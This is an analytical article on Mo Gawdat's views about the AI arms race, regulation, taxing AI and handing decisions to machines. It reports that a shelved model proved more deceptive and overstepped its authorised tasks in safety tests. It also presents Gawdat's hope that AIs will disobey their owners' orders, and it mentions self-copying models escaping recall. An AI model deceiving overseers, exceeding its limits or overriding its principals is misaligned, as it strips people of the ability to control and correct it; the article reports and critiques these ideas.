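# Mo Gawdat on AI regulation, the AI arms race and taxing AI

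## Who Mo Gawdat is and how his outlook changed from 2021 to 2026

Mo Gawdat, an Egyptian author born in 1967, is a former chief business officer of Google X, the company's lab for experimental projects such as self-driving cars and robots. Since 2021 he has written and spoken about artificial intelligence for a general audience, mostly in long podcast interviews. He believes competition between companies and between countries makes AI impossible to stop. He doubts that regulation will work in time, and in 2023 he proposed taxing AI businesses at 98%. He has revised parts of this outlook more than once, so older quotations may not reflect his current views.

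### Career

Gawdat took a degree in civil engineering at Ain Shams University in Cairo and later an MBA at the Maastricht School of Management. He started at IBM Egypt as a systems engineer, moved into sales, and then worked at the computer company NCR and, for seven and a half years, at Microsoft. Google hired him in 2007. In a June 2023 interview, transcribed in The Singju Post's *Ex-Google Officer Finally Speaks Out On The Dangers Of AI!*, he said he spent seven years as vice president for emerging markets before moving to Google X, where his job was to connect new technology with the real world. He left in 2018. By then he had published *Solve for Happy* (2017), dedicated to his son Ali, who died in 2014. Happiness has remained his other main subject, in further books and in his podcast *Slo Mo*.

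He traces his decision to leave to one experiment. Google X had a room full of robotic arms that tried to pick children's toys out of a basket without being programmed how to do it. They failed for weeks. One Friday an arm picked up a soft yellow ball, and by Monday morning every arm could pick up every yellow ball. Gawdat concluded that the machines have "a sentience to them", and in 2023 he said he thinks they are alive. The experiment doesn't support that conclusion, because learning a skill by trial and error and sharing it over a network, though impressive, has no clear bearing on whether machines are aware of anything. He argues that they are conscious by defining consciousness as awareness of oneself and one's surroundings, and by setting aside the harder philosophical questions.

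Gawdat spent nearly three decades in technology companies, which makes him a good witness on how a large firm decides what to launch and how a rival's launch changes its plans. He wrote code into his fifties, and he knows Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, and Demis Hassabis, the head of its AI laboratory DeepMind. But his senior posts were commercial, and he left Google four years before ChatGPT, so he has no inside view of the laboratories in the years his predictions cover. His career also gives him no special authority on tax design, labour markets or war, though he talks freely about all three.

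His technical claims also need checking. In the 2023 interview he put ChatGPT's IQ at 155 and said a successor ten times smarter than Einstein, with an IQ of 1,600, might be a few months away. IQ is a ranking within a population, with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, so a score of 1,600, which is 100 standard deviations above the average, is meaningless. GPT-5, the successor he had in mind, was released in August 2025, more than two years later.

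He sells books about AI and co-founded Emma.Love, an AI start-up meant to help people find lasting relationships. He advises listeners to ask what a speaker stands to gain, and that question applies to him too, though having these interests does not make him wrong.

### "Scary Smart" and the remedy of good example

Gawdat wrote *Scary Smart* in 2020 and Macmillan published it in 2021. The book is built on what he calls three inevitables. He went through them with Willy Walker, chief executive of the American property finance company Walker & Dunlop, in a 2022 company webcast. The first is that AI will happen and nobody will stop it, because no competitor trusts the others to hold back. The second is that machines will become far smarter than people. The third is that bad things will happen on the way.

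Gawdat bases the second inevitable on exponential growth, and his favourite illustration is the human genome project. Seven years into a fifteen-year plan, scientists had sequenced 1% of the genome. At a constant rate, the other 99% would take 693 more years. If the amount doubles every year, 1% becomes 2%, then 4%, and the seventh doubling passes 100%. The arithmetic is correct but harder to apply to AI, because a genome has a known length, while intelligence has no agreed unit for counting doublings. Gawdat nevertheless told Walker that machines would overtake people by 2029, which he called the expert consensus, and would be a billion times smarter by 2045 or 2049.

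Under the third inevitable he mentions job losses, software errors and two rival nations whose machines take sides. He is most frightened by the upbringing that people are giving AI. He said most investment goes into selling, gambling, spying and killing, which people more politely call recommendation engines, trading systems, security and defence. A machine that learns from this work, and from the abuse people post online, will learn that humans behave this way.

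Towards the end of the book he adds a fourth, hopeful inevitable. He describes machines as passing through three stages. They are now infants, looking to humanity for instruction. They will then become teenagers who resent being controlled by less intelligent parents, the stage the book is meant to warn about. As adults they will reach what he calls the intelligence of life itself. He argues that people fight because they believe there is not enough to go round, while nature makes more of everything, including gazelles, some of which tigers eat, and dung, which feeds the trees that feed the gazelles. In his view, a mind cleverer than ours would see that abundance is better than scarcity and would want people to share in it.

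That last step is the weakest in his outlook, and much depends on it. Even in his own illustration the system flourishes while the weak gazelles are eaten, so a machine could favour life in general and still be dangerous to particular people. Gawdat also raises the main objection himself. He told Walker that people act on their values, informed by their intelligence, and gave the example of a young woman who would dress conservatively if she grew up in the Middle East and wear a G-string if she grew up near a beach in Rio. She would be no smarter in one place than in the other. If values come from upbringing in this way, extra intelligence doesn't guarantee good ones. In an undated interview with Info-Tech Research Group, a technology advisory firm, he went further and said that intelligence is neither good nor bad in itself, and that applied to evil it would "destroy all of us". His division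 into stages softens the conflict, since upbringing could matter for the teenager while the adult turns out well regardless. But the only reason he gives for expecting the adult to turn out well is the analogy with nature.

Because Gawdat pictures AI as a child, his remedy is for ordinary people to behave so that machines learn good things from them. He likes the example of Superman, who became a hero because his adoptive father taught him to protect others; a different father might have taken him to rob a bank. *Mo Gawdat on the unstoppable growth of artificial intelligence*, an extract from the book that his publisher put online, tells readers not to click on recommended content, to avoid the harmful parts of social media while using the good parts, and to object in public to AI that spies, discriminates or kills. It also tells them to use and praise translation tools and self-driving cars.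 Gawdat skips irrelevant advertisements, but when one keeps coming back he lets it run to use up the advertiser's budget.

Gawdat suggests the public can influence AI in two ways, of which the first is more plausible. The first is consumer pressure. Companies build what people reward, so this could work if large numbers took part, though Gawdat concedes they do not. The second is that machines absorb the conduct they observe. He told Walker that if only 2% of people showed their better side online, it would put doubt in the machines' minds about humanity, but he gave no source for the figure. Recommendation systems do learn from clicks, but a chatbot's behaviour depends heavily on which answers its developer rewards or trains out after the initial training on internet text. Gawdat put the burden on the public because, he said, developers and governments lose all influence over a machine once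 it is launched. Walker had already raised a counterexample in the same conversation, a Twitter bot that Microsoft took down after it began praising Hitler.

In the extract, Gawdat also says he wants a movement of people who press for better uses of AI through their conduct and spending, without trying to ban or control it. He dismisses votes and petitions as "bureaucracies that never lead to anything more than a count". He is judging which tactics work, not arguing that laws on AI would be useless. Still, this position is far from the one he held two years later.

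### The appeal to governments in June 2023

ChatGPT's release in November 2022 gave Gawdat a much larger audience. At the start of June 2023 he appeared on *The Diary of a CEO*, British entrepreneur Steven Bartlett's podcast. Bartlett introduced the episode as probably the most important he had recorded. Gawdat was more measured at first. Asked whether this was an emergency, he said he disliked the word and preferred "urgency", because panic would repeat the mistakes of COVID. He considered robot wars like those in films possible but less pressing, and said the immediate risks were three or four years away.

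Headlines focused on his stronger statements. Fortune's *The former chief business officer at Google’s moonshot division says the need…* (2023) quoted him as calling the need for regulation "beyond an emergency". It reported that he wanted governments to regulate and to impose the 98% tax, which would slow companies down and give the industry time to discuss ethical standards. He had dismissed petitions in 2021, but now wanted the state to step in soon. He still held to the first inevitable, which he repeated in the same interview.

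An episode of *The Diary of a CEO* dated 16 May 2025 appears to be a reissue of Gawdat's 2023 conversation with Bartlett. When the two spoke again in August 2025, Bartlett said they had last met in 2023. Gawdat's remarks in the May episode therefore date from 2023 and don't show what he thought two years later.

### The change of mind in August 2025

Gawdat began the new interview, released on 4 August 2025, by saying that his position had changed in two ways (transcript in The Singju Post, *The Next 15 Years Will Be Hell Before We Get To Heaven!*, 2025). When he discussed *Scary Smart* with Bartlett, he had still believed that people could change the course of events. Now he expected a dystopia in the short term, saying "There's no escaping that." He had also begun building AI himself, hoping to make systems that understand people.

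He estimated that the dystopia would last 12 to 15 years, with signs already visible in 2024, more of them in 2026 and a clear decline from 2027. That would end it between 2039 and 2042. When Bartlett called it an AI dystopia, Gawdat corrected him, saying it would be a human one, brought about by people using AI. He said every technology magnifies what people can do, as a car magnifies walking, and AI has arrived at a time when it will magnify "the evil that men can do".

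Much of his explanation concerns power. He argues that AI concentrates power in the few companies and states that own the computing behind it, while cheap technology also spreads power widely. His example is the Houthi movement in Yemen, which sends $3,000 drones against warships worth hundreds of millions. Those at the top then feel threatened from every side and respond with surveillance and forced compliance, and everyone loses freedom. In the economy, he expects machines to take most jobs and AI investments to produce a trillionaire before 2030. The unemployed would live on a state income that the machines' owners would have every reason to cut.

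Parts of this are easy to believe, but the dates are harder to believe. Gawdat said he counted the period "exactly" as 12 to 15 years, and when Bartlett asked why the slide would begin in 2027, he talked about moneylenders, military budgets and the theory that countries fight wars to use up old weapons. He put the cost of the present American arsenal at $24 to 26 trillion, a figure he got from his AI assistant, Trixie. None of this establishes a start date or a duration. Later in the same interview he said that anyone who claims to predict the future is arrogant, which is probably the best guide to how far to trust his numbers.

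Within minutes of saying there was "no escaping" the dystopia, Gawdat added that preventing the harm was completely within human hands, but that he did not think humanity had the awareness to do so. His claim that dystopia is unavoidable is therefore a prediction about what people will choose, rather than a claim that the technology itself leads there. Evidence that people were choosing differently would count against it.

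The break with his earlier views was smaller than he made it sound. In 2022 he already expected a bad middle period followed by a good ending, and told Walker he felt optimistic about the day people hand over completely to smarter machines. In 2025 he called that handover humanity's salvation. The danger he expected in the middle period had changed from machines that resent human control to humans who control the machines too well. In *Scary Smart* he had asked readers to help prevent the harm, but by 2025 he was telling listeners to prepare for it.

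Press reports sharpened his message. Gizmodo's *The World Will Enter a 15-Year AI Dystopia in 2027* described an "inevitable AI dystopia", a fair paraphrase of his opening answer, though it leaves out his qualification. Fortune (2025) wrote that immoral executives and world leaders need to be replaced by AI. The wording about executives is the magazine's, but Gawdat did say that the only way to a better place was for "the evil people at the top" to be replaced by machines. He had been gentler about the engineers in May 2025. In *Broken Promises*, a draft chapter of his next book, Gawdat (2025) asked readers to blame neither AI nor the "geeks" who built it, many of whom believed they were improving the world.

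### The June 2026 interview and "Alive"

Gawdat returned to Bartlett's podcast on 1 June 2026. In the programme notes to The Diary Of CEO's *Tech Whistleblower* (2026), the producers say he believes artificial general intelligence (AGI) has already arrived, 30% of jobs will disappear by 2027, and the people in charge of AI are more dangerous than the technology. They add that he wants a machine smarter than all of humanity to take control. This is the producers' wording, meant to attract listeners, but it fits what he said the summer before.

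His claim about AGI follows several years of moving his forecast earlier. In 2022 he gave 2029 as the date for a machine that does everything better than people. He recalls that in 2023 he was saying 2027, and in August 2025 he said 2026 at the latest. Moving the date earlier was reasonable because AI advanced very quickly in those years. Whether AGI has now been reached depends on whether he still means *everything*, as he did in 2022, or something looser. His figure for jobs is easier to test and can be checked in 2027.

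The same notes gave October 2026 as the release date for his next book, *Alive*, but it did not come out then. The Portobello Bookshop in Edinburgh had listed it for 15 October at 288 pages. In late November the Swedish bookseller Akademibokhandeln listed the hardback at 400 pages, due on 25 February 2027. The Australian shop Booktopia gives 2 March 2027 for the e-book.

Until then, only the booksellers' descriptions are available. Gawdat wrote the book "alongside" Trixie, a character he assembled from several language models. Its three parts cover how AI reached its present state, the hard times ahead, and the utopia after them. The second part discusses politics, the economy and other areas of life, and according to the earlier description, the book would include a thirteen-step framework for coping with the changes. None of the descriptions mentions regulation, a tax or an international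 body, but sales copy is weak evidence of what a 400-page book contains.

The copy differs on one point from what Gawdat told Bartlett in August 2025. The newer description returns to the language of *Scary Smart*, in which AI is an infant that takes on the values of those who raise it, and it says that superintelligence is inevitable but a dystopian future is not. The publisher may have wanted to sell a hopeful book, or Gawdat may have changed his mind again.

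## Why Gawdat thinks the AI race cannot be stopped

Gawdat has worded the first inevitable in several ways, some much stronger than others. In the Walker & Dunlop webcast, Walker summed it up as the claim that AI is here to stay, which hardly anyone would dispute. In 2023 Gawdat told Bartlett that AI "will not be stopped". By August 2025 he was calling the first inevitable the first dilemma and describing a race that constantly accelerates. AI could be here to stay without anyone racing to improve it, so the 2025 version needs a separate argument. Gawdat still bases that argument on the mistrust he described in *Scary Smart*, and he thinks nothing technical prevents a halt.

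### The argument and his examples

Gawdat argues that an AI developer gains by pushing ahead whatever its rivals do. If they hold back, it takes the lead, and if they don't, it avoids falling behind. He thinks the lead is so valuable because the owners of AI platforms will keep the money and the power. In The Singju Post's transcript of the August 2025 interview, he says the best hunter in a tribe could feed it for a few extra days, the best farmer could feed it for a season, and the best industrialist could employ a whole city. Each grew richer than the one before because the tools did more of the work, and he expects the platform owners to come next.

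Countries compete for military advantage. In Young and Profiting's *Mo Gawdat*, a 2023 podcast interview with host Hala Taha, Gawdat said that a nation whose AI could seize control of another's nuclear arsenal would already have won the war. Defenders also have to keep up, because if hackers use AI to break into banks, someone needs a smarter AI to keep them out.

Gawdat argues that the race accelerates because rivals copy every shortcut. His example in 2025 was AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which several AI agents look for improvements to the company's own code. Once one company lets an AI design its next AI, he doubts that any competitor will hold back for fear of giving up too much control.

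He then argues that no developer can check whether the others have stopped. His main example is Sundar Pichai's response to the pause letter of March 2023, which asked laboratories to stop training their most powerful systems for six months. As Gawdat tells it, Pichai said he could not stop because Google would suffer if others carried on. Meta might promise to stop and continue in secret, he said, and even if every large company complied, there would still be a 14-year-old writing code in a garage. When Gawdat told the story to Taha, he mentioned two children in Singapore instead of the teenager. The wording changes between interviews, so these lines are Gawdat's paraphrase rather than quotations from Pichai. Gawdat adds that countries can detect a nuclear test anywhere in the world, but have no equivalent for AI.

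Gawdat thinks nobody will stop, because Google is competing with Meta and America with China. Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026) reported that Demis Hassabis, who runs an AI laboratory, also worries about this pressure and fears a "race to the bottom" among the top AI companies, though he thinks smart, fast-moving regulation could help.

The garage is the weakest of Gawdat's examples. He told Bartlett in 2023 that the code of a GPT model is only 2,000 lines long, and a talented teenager could write that much. But training a leading model also takes huge numbers of specialised chips, and the pause letter covered only the most powerful systems. By 2025 Gawdat agreed that five or six companies make the main language models. He can point to DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose model, he said, did the job for a thirtieth of the cost and could run on a computer with no network connection.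 Cheaper methods let more developers compete, but not everyone. Inspectors could count large data centres, though finding out what runs inside them is harder than detecting the tremor from a bomb test.

Gawdat shared the wish of the pause letter's signatories to slow AI companies down, but he didn't believe that asking them would do it. In The Singju Post's transcript of his podcast interview with Bartlett, he says "The open letter would not work", and that stopping AI would not work either. He wanted AI to become expensive, so that development continued while governments collected money to deal with its effects. Fortune, covering the same interview, wrote that he wanted a tax to force a temporary halt, and placed him alongside Elon Musk and Steve Wozniak among those calling for AI experiments to cease. That reading is partly understandable, since Fortune also spoke to him separately, and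 he told Bartlett that the easiest thing would be to put everything on hold. But when Bartlett objected that this didn't sound realistic, Gawdat agreed.

### Is it really a prisoner's dilemma?

Gawdat calls the race a prisoner's dilemma but doesn't put numbers on it. *Artificial Superintelligence, Certainty of Doom, and the Logic of Selfishness* (Levinson, 2026) describes the textbook case, in which the police hold two suspects in separate cells. Each does better by informing on the other, so both inform, and both end up worse off than if they had kept quiet.

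Suppose two AI developers each choose between racing and restraint. The payoffs below are illustrative and are not Gawdat's. Higher numbers are better.

| What the developers do | Prisoner's dilemma | Changed payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Both restrain | 3 each | 4 each |
| Both race | 2 each | 2 each |
| One races, the other restrains | Racer 4, restrainer 1 | Racer 3, restrainer 1 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, a developer whose rival holds back gets 4 points by racing and 3 by holding back. If the rival races, the developer gets 2 by racing and 1 by holding back. Racing is one point better either way, so both race and get 2 each, when they could have had 3 each by holding back. Trust doesn't change this result, because a developer who was certain that its rival would hold back would still race.

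With the changed payoffs, the best choice depends on what the rival does. If the rival restrains, restraint yields 4 and racing yields 3, but if the rival races, racing is still better. Game theorists call this an assurance game. Let *p* be the probability that one developer assigns to the other restraining. The expected payoff is then 4*p* + (1 − *p*) = 1 + 3*p* for restraint and 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + *p* for racing, so restraint is better when *p* is above one half. If both developers think the other is more likely than not to restrain, neither has a reason to break the arrangement. Otherwise they race, which is also stable.

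Trust gets harder as the number of players grows. If a single racer is enough to spoil restraint for everyone, a laboratory with five rivals, each deciding independently, would have to be about 87% sure of each one to have an even chance that all five hold back. Restraint would be hopeless if every teenager working in a garage counted as a rival, but they probably don't.

Gawdat calls the race a prisoner's dilemma, but much of what he says fits the assurance game better. In his story, Pichai asks for a guarantee that Meta and Amazon will stop too, which in a true prisoner's dilemma would give him no reason to stop. Gawdat also told Taha that if everyone agreed the danger was existential, people could stop, and wake up and have a cup of coffee instead of writing AI code. Both examples describe players who want to stop but are afraid of being the only ones who do. But his remark about seizing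 a rival's nuclear arsenal suggests a prisoner's dilemma, because a country that could win outright would be tempted to race even if it trusted its rival to stop.

Which game fits AI probably depends on how dangerous the players think it is. A company that expects a rushed system to ruin everyone, including the winner, should prefer shared restraint to a lead of its own. It should prefer the lead if it thinks the danger is small or will fall mostly on other people. Two companies can therefore be playing different games over the same technology. If so, evidence about the dangers could change behaviour as much as a treaty would.

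Gawdat's favourite historical example, the atomic bomb, shows how much beliefs about a rival matter. In Info-Tech Research Group's *Ex-Google Officer on AI, Capitalism, and the Future of Humanity*, he recalls asking Trixie, his AI assistant, why Robert Oppenheimer built the bomb. It answered that the Americans feared a German one. When he pressed it, it added that the Germans had started work and stopped after about three and a half months. The dates are wrong, since German scientists studied uranium throughout the war, but the army did give up on building a bomb in early 1942. Gawdat concludes that fear overrode reason and that the world could have avoided nuclear weapons. But the Americans carried on even after an Allied intelligence mission found in late 1944 that Germany had no bomb. Learning that a rival has stopped doesn't always end a race, particularly when there is another enemy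 to fight and the money is already spent.

The table also covers only one round, whereas AI companies compete again with every new model. Even in a prisoner's dilemma, restraint can last if each side can see what the other did and respond in kind. Verification does matter when the game is repeated, and Gawdat is right to emphasize it.

### Does the law oblige Pichai to keep going?

In 2023 Gawdat said that Pichai's responsibility to shareholders required him to keep developing AI. Two years later he described this as a legal obligation, telling Bartlett that Pichai is a good man who is "liable by law to continue to advance the agenda" and that there is "absolutely no doubt about it".

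It is very doubtful that the law requires Google to keep racing. Its parent company, Alphabet, was incorporated in Delaware in 2015. Directors there owe duties of care and loyalty to the company and its shareholders, but the courts give them wide discretion. Under the business judgment rule, a judge presumes that directors who informed themselves, acted in good faith and had no conflict of interest made a legitimate decision, even if it cost the company money. No rule requires a technology company to develop a particular product at a particular speed. Pichai, who sits on Alphabet's board, could argue for slowing down because an unsafe system might bring lawsuits, drive away customers or provoke harsh regulation.

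A Delaware court did set a limit in a 2010 case about the classified-advertising site Craigslist, holding that directors of a for-profit company could not defend a policy that openly rejected the aim of increasing its value for shareholders. A chief executive might therefore run into legal trouble for announcing that Google would abandon AI for the good of humanity, whatever the cost to investors, but almost certainly not for delaying a model by six months on safety grounds.

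A safer claim for Gawdat to make would have been that Pichai faces commercial pressure. A company that falls behind can lose customers, staff and investors' confidence, and a board can replace its chief executive without any breach of law. But this pressure varies between companies. When Gawdat spoke, Larry Page and Sergey Brin together held a majority of Alphabet's votes, so outside shareholders could not have removed Pichai against their wishes.

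### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

In the same interview Gawdat said that AI was moving so fast that no developer "has the choice to slow down", naming OpenAI, Google, China and America. A little over a year later, OpenAI did slow down. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026) that the company had dropped its planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a system behaves as its developers intend. According to The Wall Street Journal, the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to its authorised tasks. OpenAI has since written in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that stricter requirements are slowing its releases.

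Taken literally, Gawdat's claim was wrong. A company actively competing in the race held back a major model because of its own safety tests, though no law or treaty forced it to.

But the delay was short. GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November, as Zvi Mowshowitz noted in his newsletter *AI #195* (November 2026), only weeks after the date OpenAI had planned for its predecessor. Delaying a release is also different from stopping development. A company that shelves a model loses some sales and publicity, but it can keep its researchers, train a successor and learn from what went wrong. The pause letter asked for a bigger sacrifice, a stop to training itself, which OpenAI did not make. The case shows that competing companies can still be cautious about what they sell and when. It is much weaker evidence about whether a company would stop building stronger systems while its rivals carried on, which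 the first inevitable rules out.

According to Shortform's summary of the June 2026 episode of The Diary Of A CEO, Gawdat has since praised another company, Anthropic, as a rare example of integrity for refusing to let its AI be used for surveillance or targeting, at the possible cost of contracts worth $500 million. The refusal suggests that companies have some choice, but again the company restricted a use of AI and went on developing it. In the same summary, Gawdat still describes the race as a prisoner's dilemma, with nations too afraid of one another for a treaty to be enforceable.

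### A CERN of AI

In 2025, Gawdat offered Bartlett two ways out of the race. One was a CERN of AI, in which a government with plenty of computing power would invite all the world's AI scientists to build AI for everyone. He suggested Abu Dhabi or Saudi Arabia as the host, and said he had been advocating the idea for a year and a half.

Gawdat argues that rivals cooperate when they see either that fighting would destroy them both (mutually assured destruction) or that working together would make them both better off (mutually assured prosperity). He cites nuclear arms limits as an example of mutually assured destruction, and CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva, as an example of mutually assured prosperity. No country could build such a laboratory alone, he says, so countries pool their scientists and share the results. He would much prefer AI to follow CERN's example, because he fears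 that countries will sign a treaty to avoid destruction only after a disaster.

CERN is the more attractive model, but it is the weaker precedent because its members had little to gain by racing. None could afford the machines alone, and nobody expected particle physics to attract customers or win a war. In AI, several companies can already build leading systems on their own, and each hopes to profit by beating the others.

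Nuclear arms control is a closer comparison, because bitter rivals accepted limits on weapons they badly wanted. But Gawdat told Bartlett that some countries refuse to sign, told Taha that the large powers kept developing bombs while denying them to smaller countries, and told Info-Tech's interviewer that the nuclear treaty didn't seem to have worked well at all. The agreements also relied on each side's ability to detect cheating, which he says is missing for AI.

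A CERN of AI would still develop AI, so it is compatible with Gawdat's claim that AI will not be stopped. But if rivals can agree to create one, his claim that competitors cannot stop competing is wrong. He has softened that second claim in places. He told Info-Tech Research Group that by "inevitable" he means only his own conviction, and that people can shorten the coming dystopia or make it milder. The change of name from "inevitable" to "dilemma" also suggests a weaker claim, since some dilemmas have solutions. The most consistent reading is that the race will continue unless the main competitors find a reason to trust one another, though his statements that slowing down is impossible go further.

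The joint project would also need the same verification as a pause, because a country could send scientists to it and keep a secret programme at home. And somebody would have to persuade the leading companies to give up their lead, which Gawdat calls the only challenge. He suggests offering the powerful as many yachts as they like, because he expects robots to make them for free. This seems unlikely to work on people who, by his own account, also want the status and power of getting there first.

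### Handing over to the machines

His other way out, the second dilemma, needs no agreement, because the people running the race lose power by competing. If one law firm uses AI, others must follow or become irrelevant, and he expects the same of armies. Once a machine controls one side's missiles, human generals on the other side are too slow to respond, so they hand control to a machine as well. He told Info-Tech's interviewer that this was 12 to 15 years away, but later in the conversation said five to seven years, or 12 at most.

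Competition pushes people to delegate decisions that depend on speed, but not necessarily every decision. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement wasn't binding, but it showed that the two strongest competitors in AI recognized the danger. Gawdat now calls the handover to machines humanity's salvation, but he described this danger himself in 2023, when he told Bartlett that a country might start a war if it learned that its enemy had given a machine control of its nuclear weapons.

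Delegating a decision to a machine also leaves open what the machine will try to achieve. Bartlett asked why a Chinese AI and an American AI wouldn't fight for their countries as human leaders do. Gawdat conceded that they would at first, and said this was why he predicted a dystopia. He believes they will later see that they have been given the wrong objective, ignore national borders and become one brain. He thinks an AI ordered to kill a million people would instead settle the matter with the enemy's AI in a microsecond. His hope therefore depends on machines disobeying their owners for good reasons.

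He supports this with what he calls the minimum energy principle:

1. The universe tends towards disorder, or entropy. A dropped mug breaks and doesn't reassemble itself.
2. Intelligence brings order to that chaos.
3. The more intelligent a being is, the less it wastes. Someone who can build a business for $200,000 won't choose to spend a million.
4. Killing people and destroying ecosystems waste energy, money and lives.
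5. A superintelligent AI will therefore avoid doing either.

The physics adds very little to the argument. The minimum energy principle in thermodynamics describes how physical systems settle into equilibrium and has no bearing on what an intelligent being wants. The argument rests on the third and fourth steps, which depend on the word "waste", but whether something is wasteful depends on the goal. Intelligence can improve the means without improving the goal. An efficient machine would help a company clear a forest with less fuel, or help a general destroy a city with fewer resources.

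Bartlett came close to this objection. He asked whether an AI devoted to efficiency would object to the demands people place on health and social services. Gawdat said it definitely would, and that the machines also wouldn't let people fly back and forth between London and California. Bartlett then suggested that his future children would count as an inefficiency. Gawdat replied that this assumes life is an inefficiency, and returned to his analogy with nature's abundance. But his reply assumes the machine has the goal of helping living things flourish, which doesn't follow from efficiency alone. A machine with that goal might well treat people kindly, but Gawdat would still need to explain why it would have the goal.

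The idea that the two machines would make peace is more plausible. War destroys things that both sides value, so there is usually some settlement that both would prefer to fighting, and very capable negotiators might find it more often than human leaders do. A settlement that suits two machines could still be bad for the people living under them.

In 2023 Gawdat asked Bartlett to imagine an AI that noticed oxygen was rusting its circuits and found a way to reduce the amount in the air. The AI would have nothing against people, but they would die as insects do when a farmer sprays a field. He put the chance of this at zero for at least the next 50 years. His reason was that humans using AI would cause a catastrophe first, and he didn't suggest that the machine would be too intelligent to do it.

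## What Gawdat expects from regulation

Since 2023 Gawdat has called on governments to regulate AI, and in the same interviews he has explained why he expects them to do it badly or late. He can consistently call for regulation without expecting governments to do it well or on time. But when he gives reasons that would make regulation impossible, it is unclear what he is asking for.

### The angry teenager

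In his 2023 appeal, Gawdat said lawmakers had to act before AI "becomes too smart to be regulated", Fortune reported. In an interview with Bartlett that year, transcribed by The Singju Post, he said people can regulate AI only until it is smarter than they are, after which "you can't regulate an angry teenager".

He thought this was different from a government regulating a business. ChatGPT could already improve on human programmers' code, he said, and software agents could prompt it two million times an hour, while Bartlett might manage 200 prompts a day. He added that nobody knows what all the copies of AI around the world are learning. When Bartlett then suggested going to OpenAI's headquarters and pulling out the plug, Gawdat replied that OpenAI was not the problem.

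The comparison with a teenager is mistaken because laws on AI bind the companies that own the machines, not the machines themselves. Those companies have offices, bank accounts and data centres that governments can reach, however clever their products are. Most copies of a model also don't learn anything lasting from their users, because the developer fixes the model's internal settings before release. There is a point of no return, but it depends more on how widely a model has been distributed than on how intelligent it is. A company can switch off a model that runs on its own servers, but nobody can recall one that thousands of people have downloaded. Gawdat's view that the point depends on intelligence would also be true if a machine could copy itself onto other people's computers.

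It is also unclear when his time limit runs out. In August 2025 he told Bartlett that AI was already smarter than him at everything, yet he still wanted listeners to lobby their governments. Perhaps the limit is the point when AI is smarter than everyone. In September 2026 the Greek technology site Techblog reported his prediction that AI would make the world unrecognisable by the end of 2027. That would give legislators little more than a year, whereas the European Union took more than three years to turn its proposal for an AI law into an Act.

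### Acting alone

Gawdat told Fortune that regulation would be very difficult because no country wants to put itself at a disadvantage by holding back alone. He sees the same prisoner's dilemma between companies. Bremmer's (2026) *The world isn't governing AI fast enough* gives his view some support, describing the two leading countries, the United States and China, as heading for confrontation on AI instead of cooperation.

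But governments have acted without waiting for their rivals. By September 2023 China had rules for generative AI, while a speaker quoted by Fortune (2023) complained that the United States and Britain had "no red lines whatsoever". In 2024 the EU adopted its AI Act, which covers any company that puts AI on the European market, wherever it is based. An American developer can therefore avoid the Act only by giving up its European customers. This makes acting alone less of a disadvantage than Gawdat suggests, though it is still a disadvantage. Turk (2024), in *Regulating artificial intelligence*, argued that the Act would hurt European innovation in particular.

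Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate the general-purpose models behind products such as chatbots, restrict their access to the market and fine their providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%…* (August 2026).

Both laws leave out much of what countries are competing over. The AI Act excludes military and national security uses, and China's 2023 rules cover services offered to the public but not laboratory research. Governments have therefore been most willing to act alone where doing so least weakens them against a rival. This supports a narrower version of Gawdat's doubt, which is that no country will be the first to restrict its own most advanced research.

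The United States, home to most of the leading AI laboratories, has relied on voluntary commitments. Companies signed a set of these, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, with President Trump on 29 September 2026. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls, which the auditors will presumably check, are due a month later, by 31 January 2027.

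The companies have only promised to meet these dates, so missing them breaks no law. Still, rivals accepted the same deadlines together, so none had to go first, which is some evidence that competitors can agree. The agreement doesn't address Gawdat's doubt about countries, because all six companies are American and hiring an auditor doesn't require anyone to slow down. Sebastian Mallaby, who wrote a recent book on DeepMind, argues in Chatham House's *We are at a moment of peril with AI* (2026) that regulation is urgent and that Europe will have to follow the American lead. If he is right, the American approach may matter more, though it is the weaker of the two.

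### Acting late

Gawdat also fears that governments will start drafting rules only after AI has done serious harm. He usually compares this to COVID. In 2023 he told Bartlett that two weeks of everyone in the world staying at home when the first patient fell ill would have been enough to stop the pandemic. Instead, he said, people responded with ignorance, then arrogance, debate and blame, and everyone looked after their own interests. In 2025 he said governments could at least have reacted at patient 50.

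The comparison makes early action look easier than it was. Doctors in Wuhan did not recognise a new disease until dozens of people had caught it, and nobody has identified the first patient with certainty. Governments can be late because they are selfish or slow, but also because early signs are hard to interpret. Acting early also means guessing. Bartlett said the EU's data protection law, GDPR, was well intentioned but left people clicking on annoying notices on every web page, and Gawdat agreed.

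The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, 19 months before ChatGPT came out, so Gawdat was wrong to suggest that nobody would draft anything until disaster struck. But the first draft had no separate rules for general-purpose models. Legislators added them during the negotiations, which, as Turk noted, sped up after the success of applications such as ChatGPT. Developers' duties began in August 2025 and the Commission's enforcement powers a year later, more than five years after the proposal. The EU started in time but took so long that the technology changed in the meantime, which is close to what Gawdat feared.

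Like Gawdat, Bill Gates thinks governments are behind. Gates, until recently an optimist about AI, told Reuters that no government in the world is ready for the changes it will bring, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Governments Worldwide Are Way Behind on AI, Says Bill Gates* (2026). He was talking about jobs, attacks and addiction to AI companions as well as safety, and a law on AI models would address only some of these.

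### What counts as AI

In 2023 Gawdat asked how a government could define AI. If using it meant paying a little more tax, he said, a company would call its product "advanced technological progress" and carry on. A young developer in a garage would escape the tax too. He raised this problem when discussing a tax, but it applies to any law that singles out AI.

The AI Act deals with the simplest version of this trick by defining AI by what it does. An AI system, in the Act's terms:

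- runs on a machine and works with some degree of autonomy;
- infers from the input it receives how to produce outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions; and
- produces outputs that can influence a physical or virtual environment.

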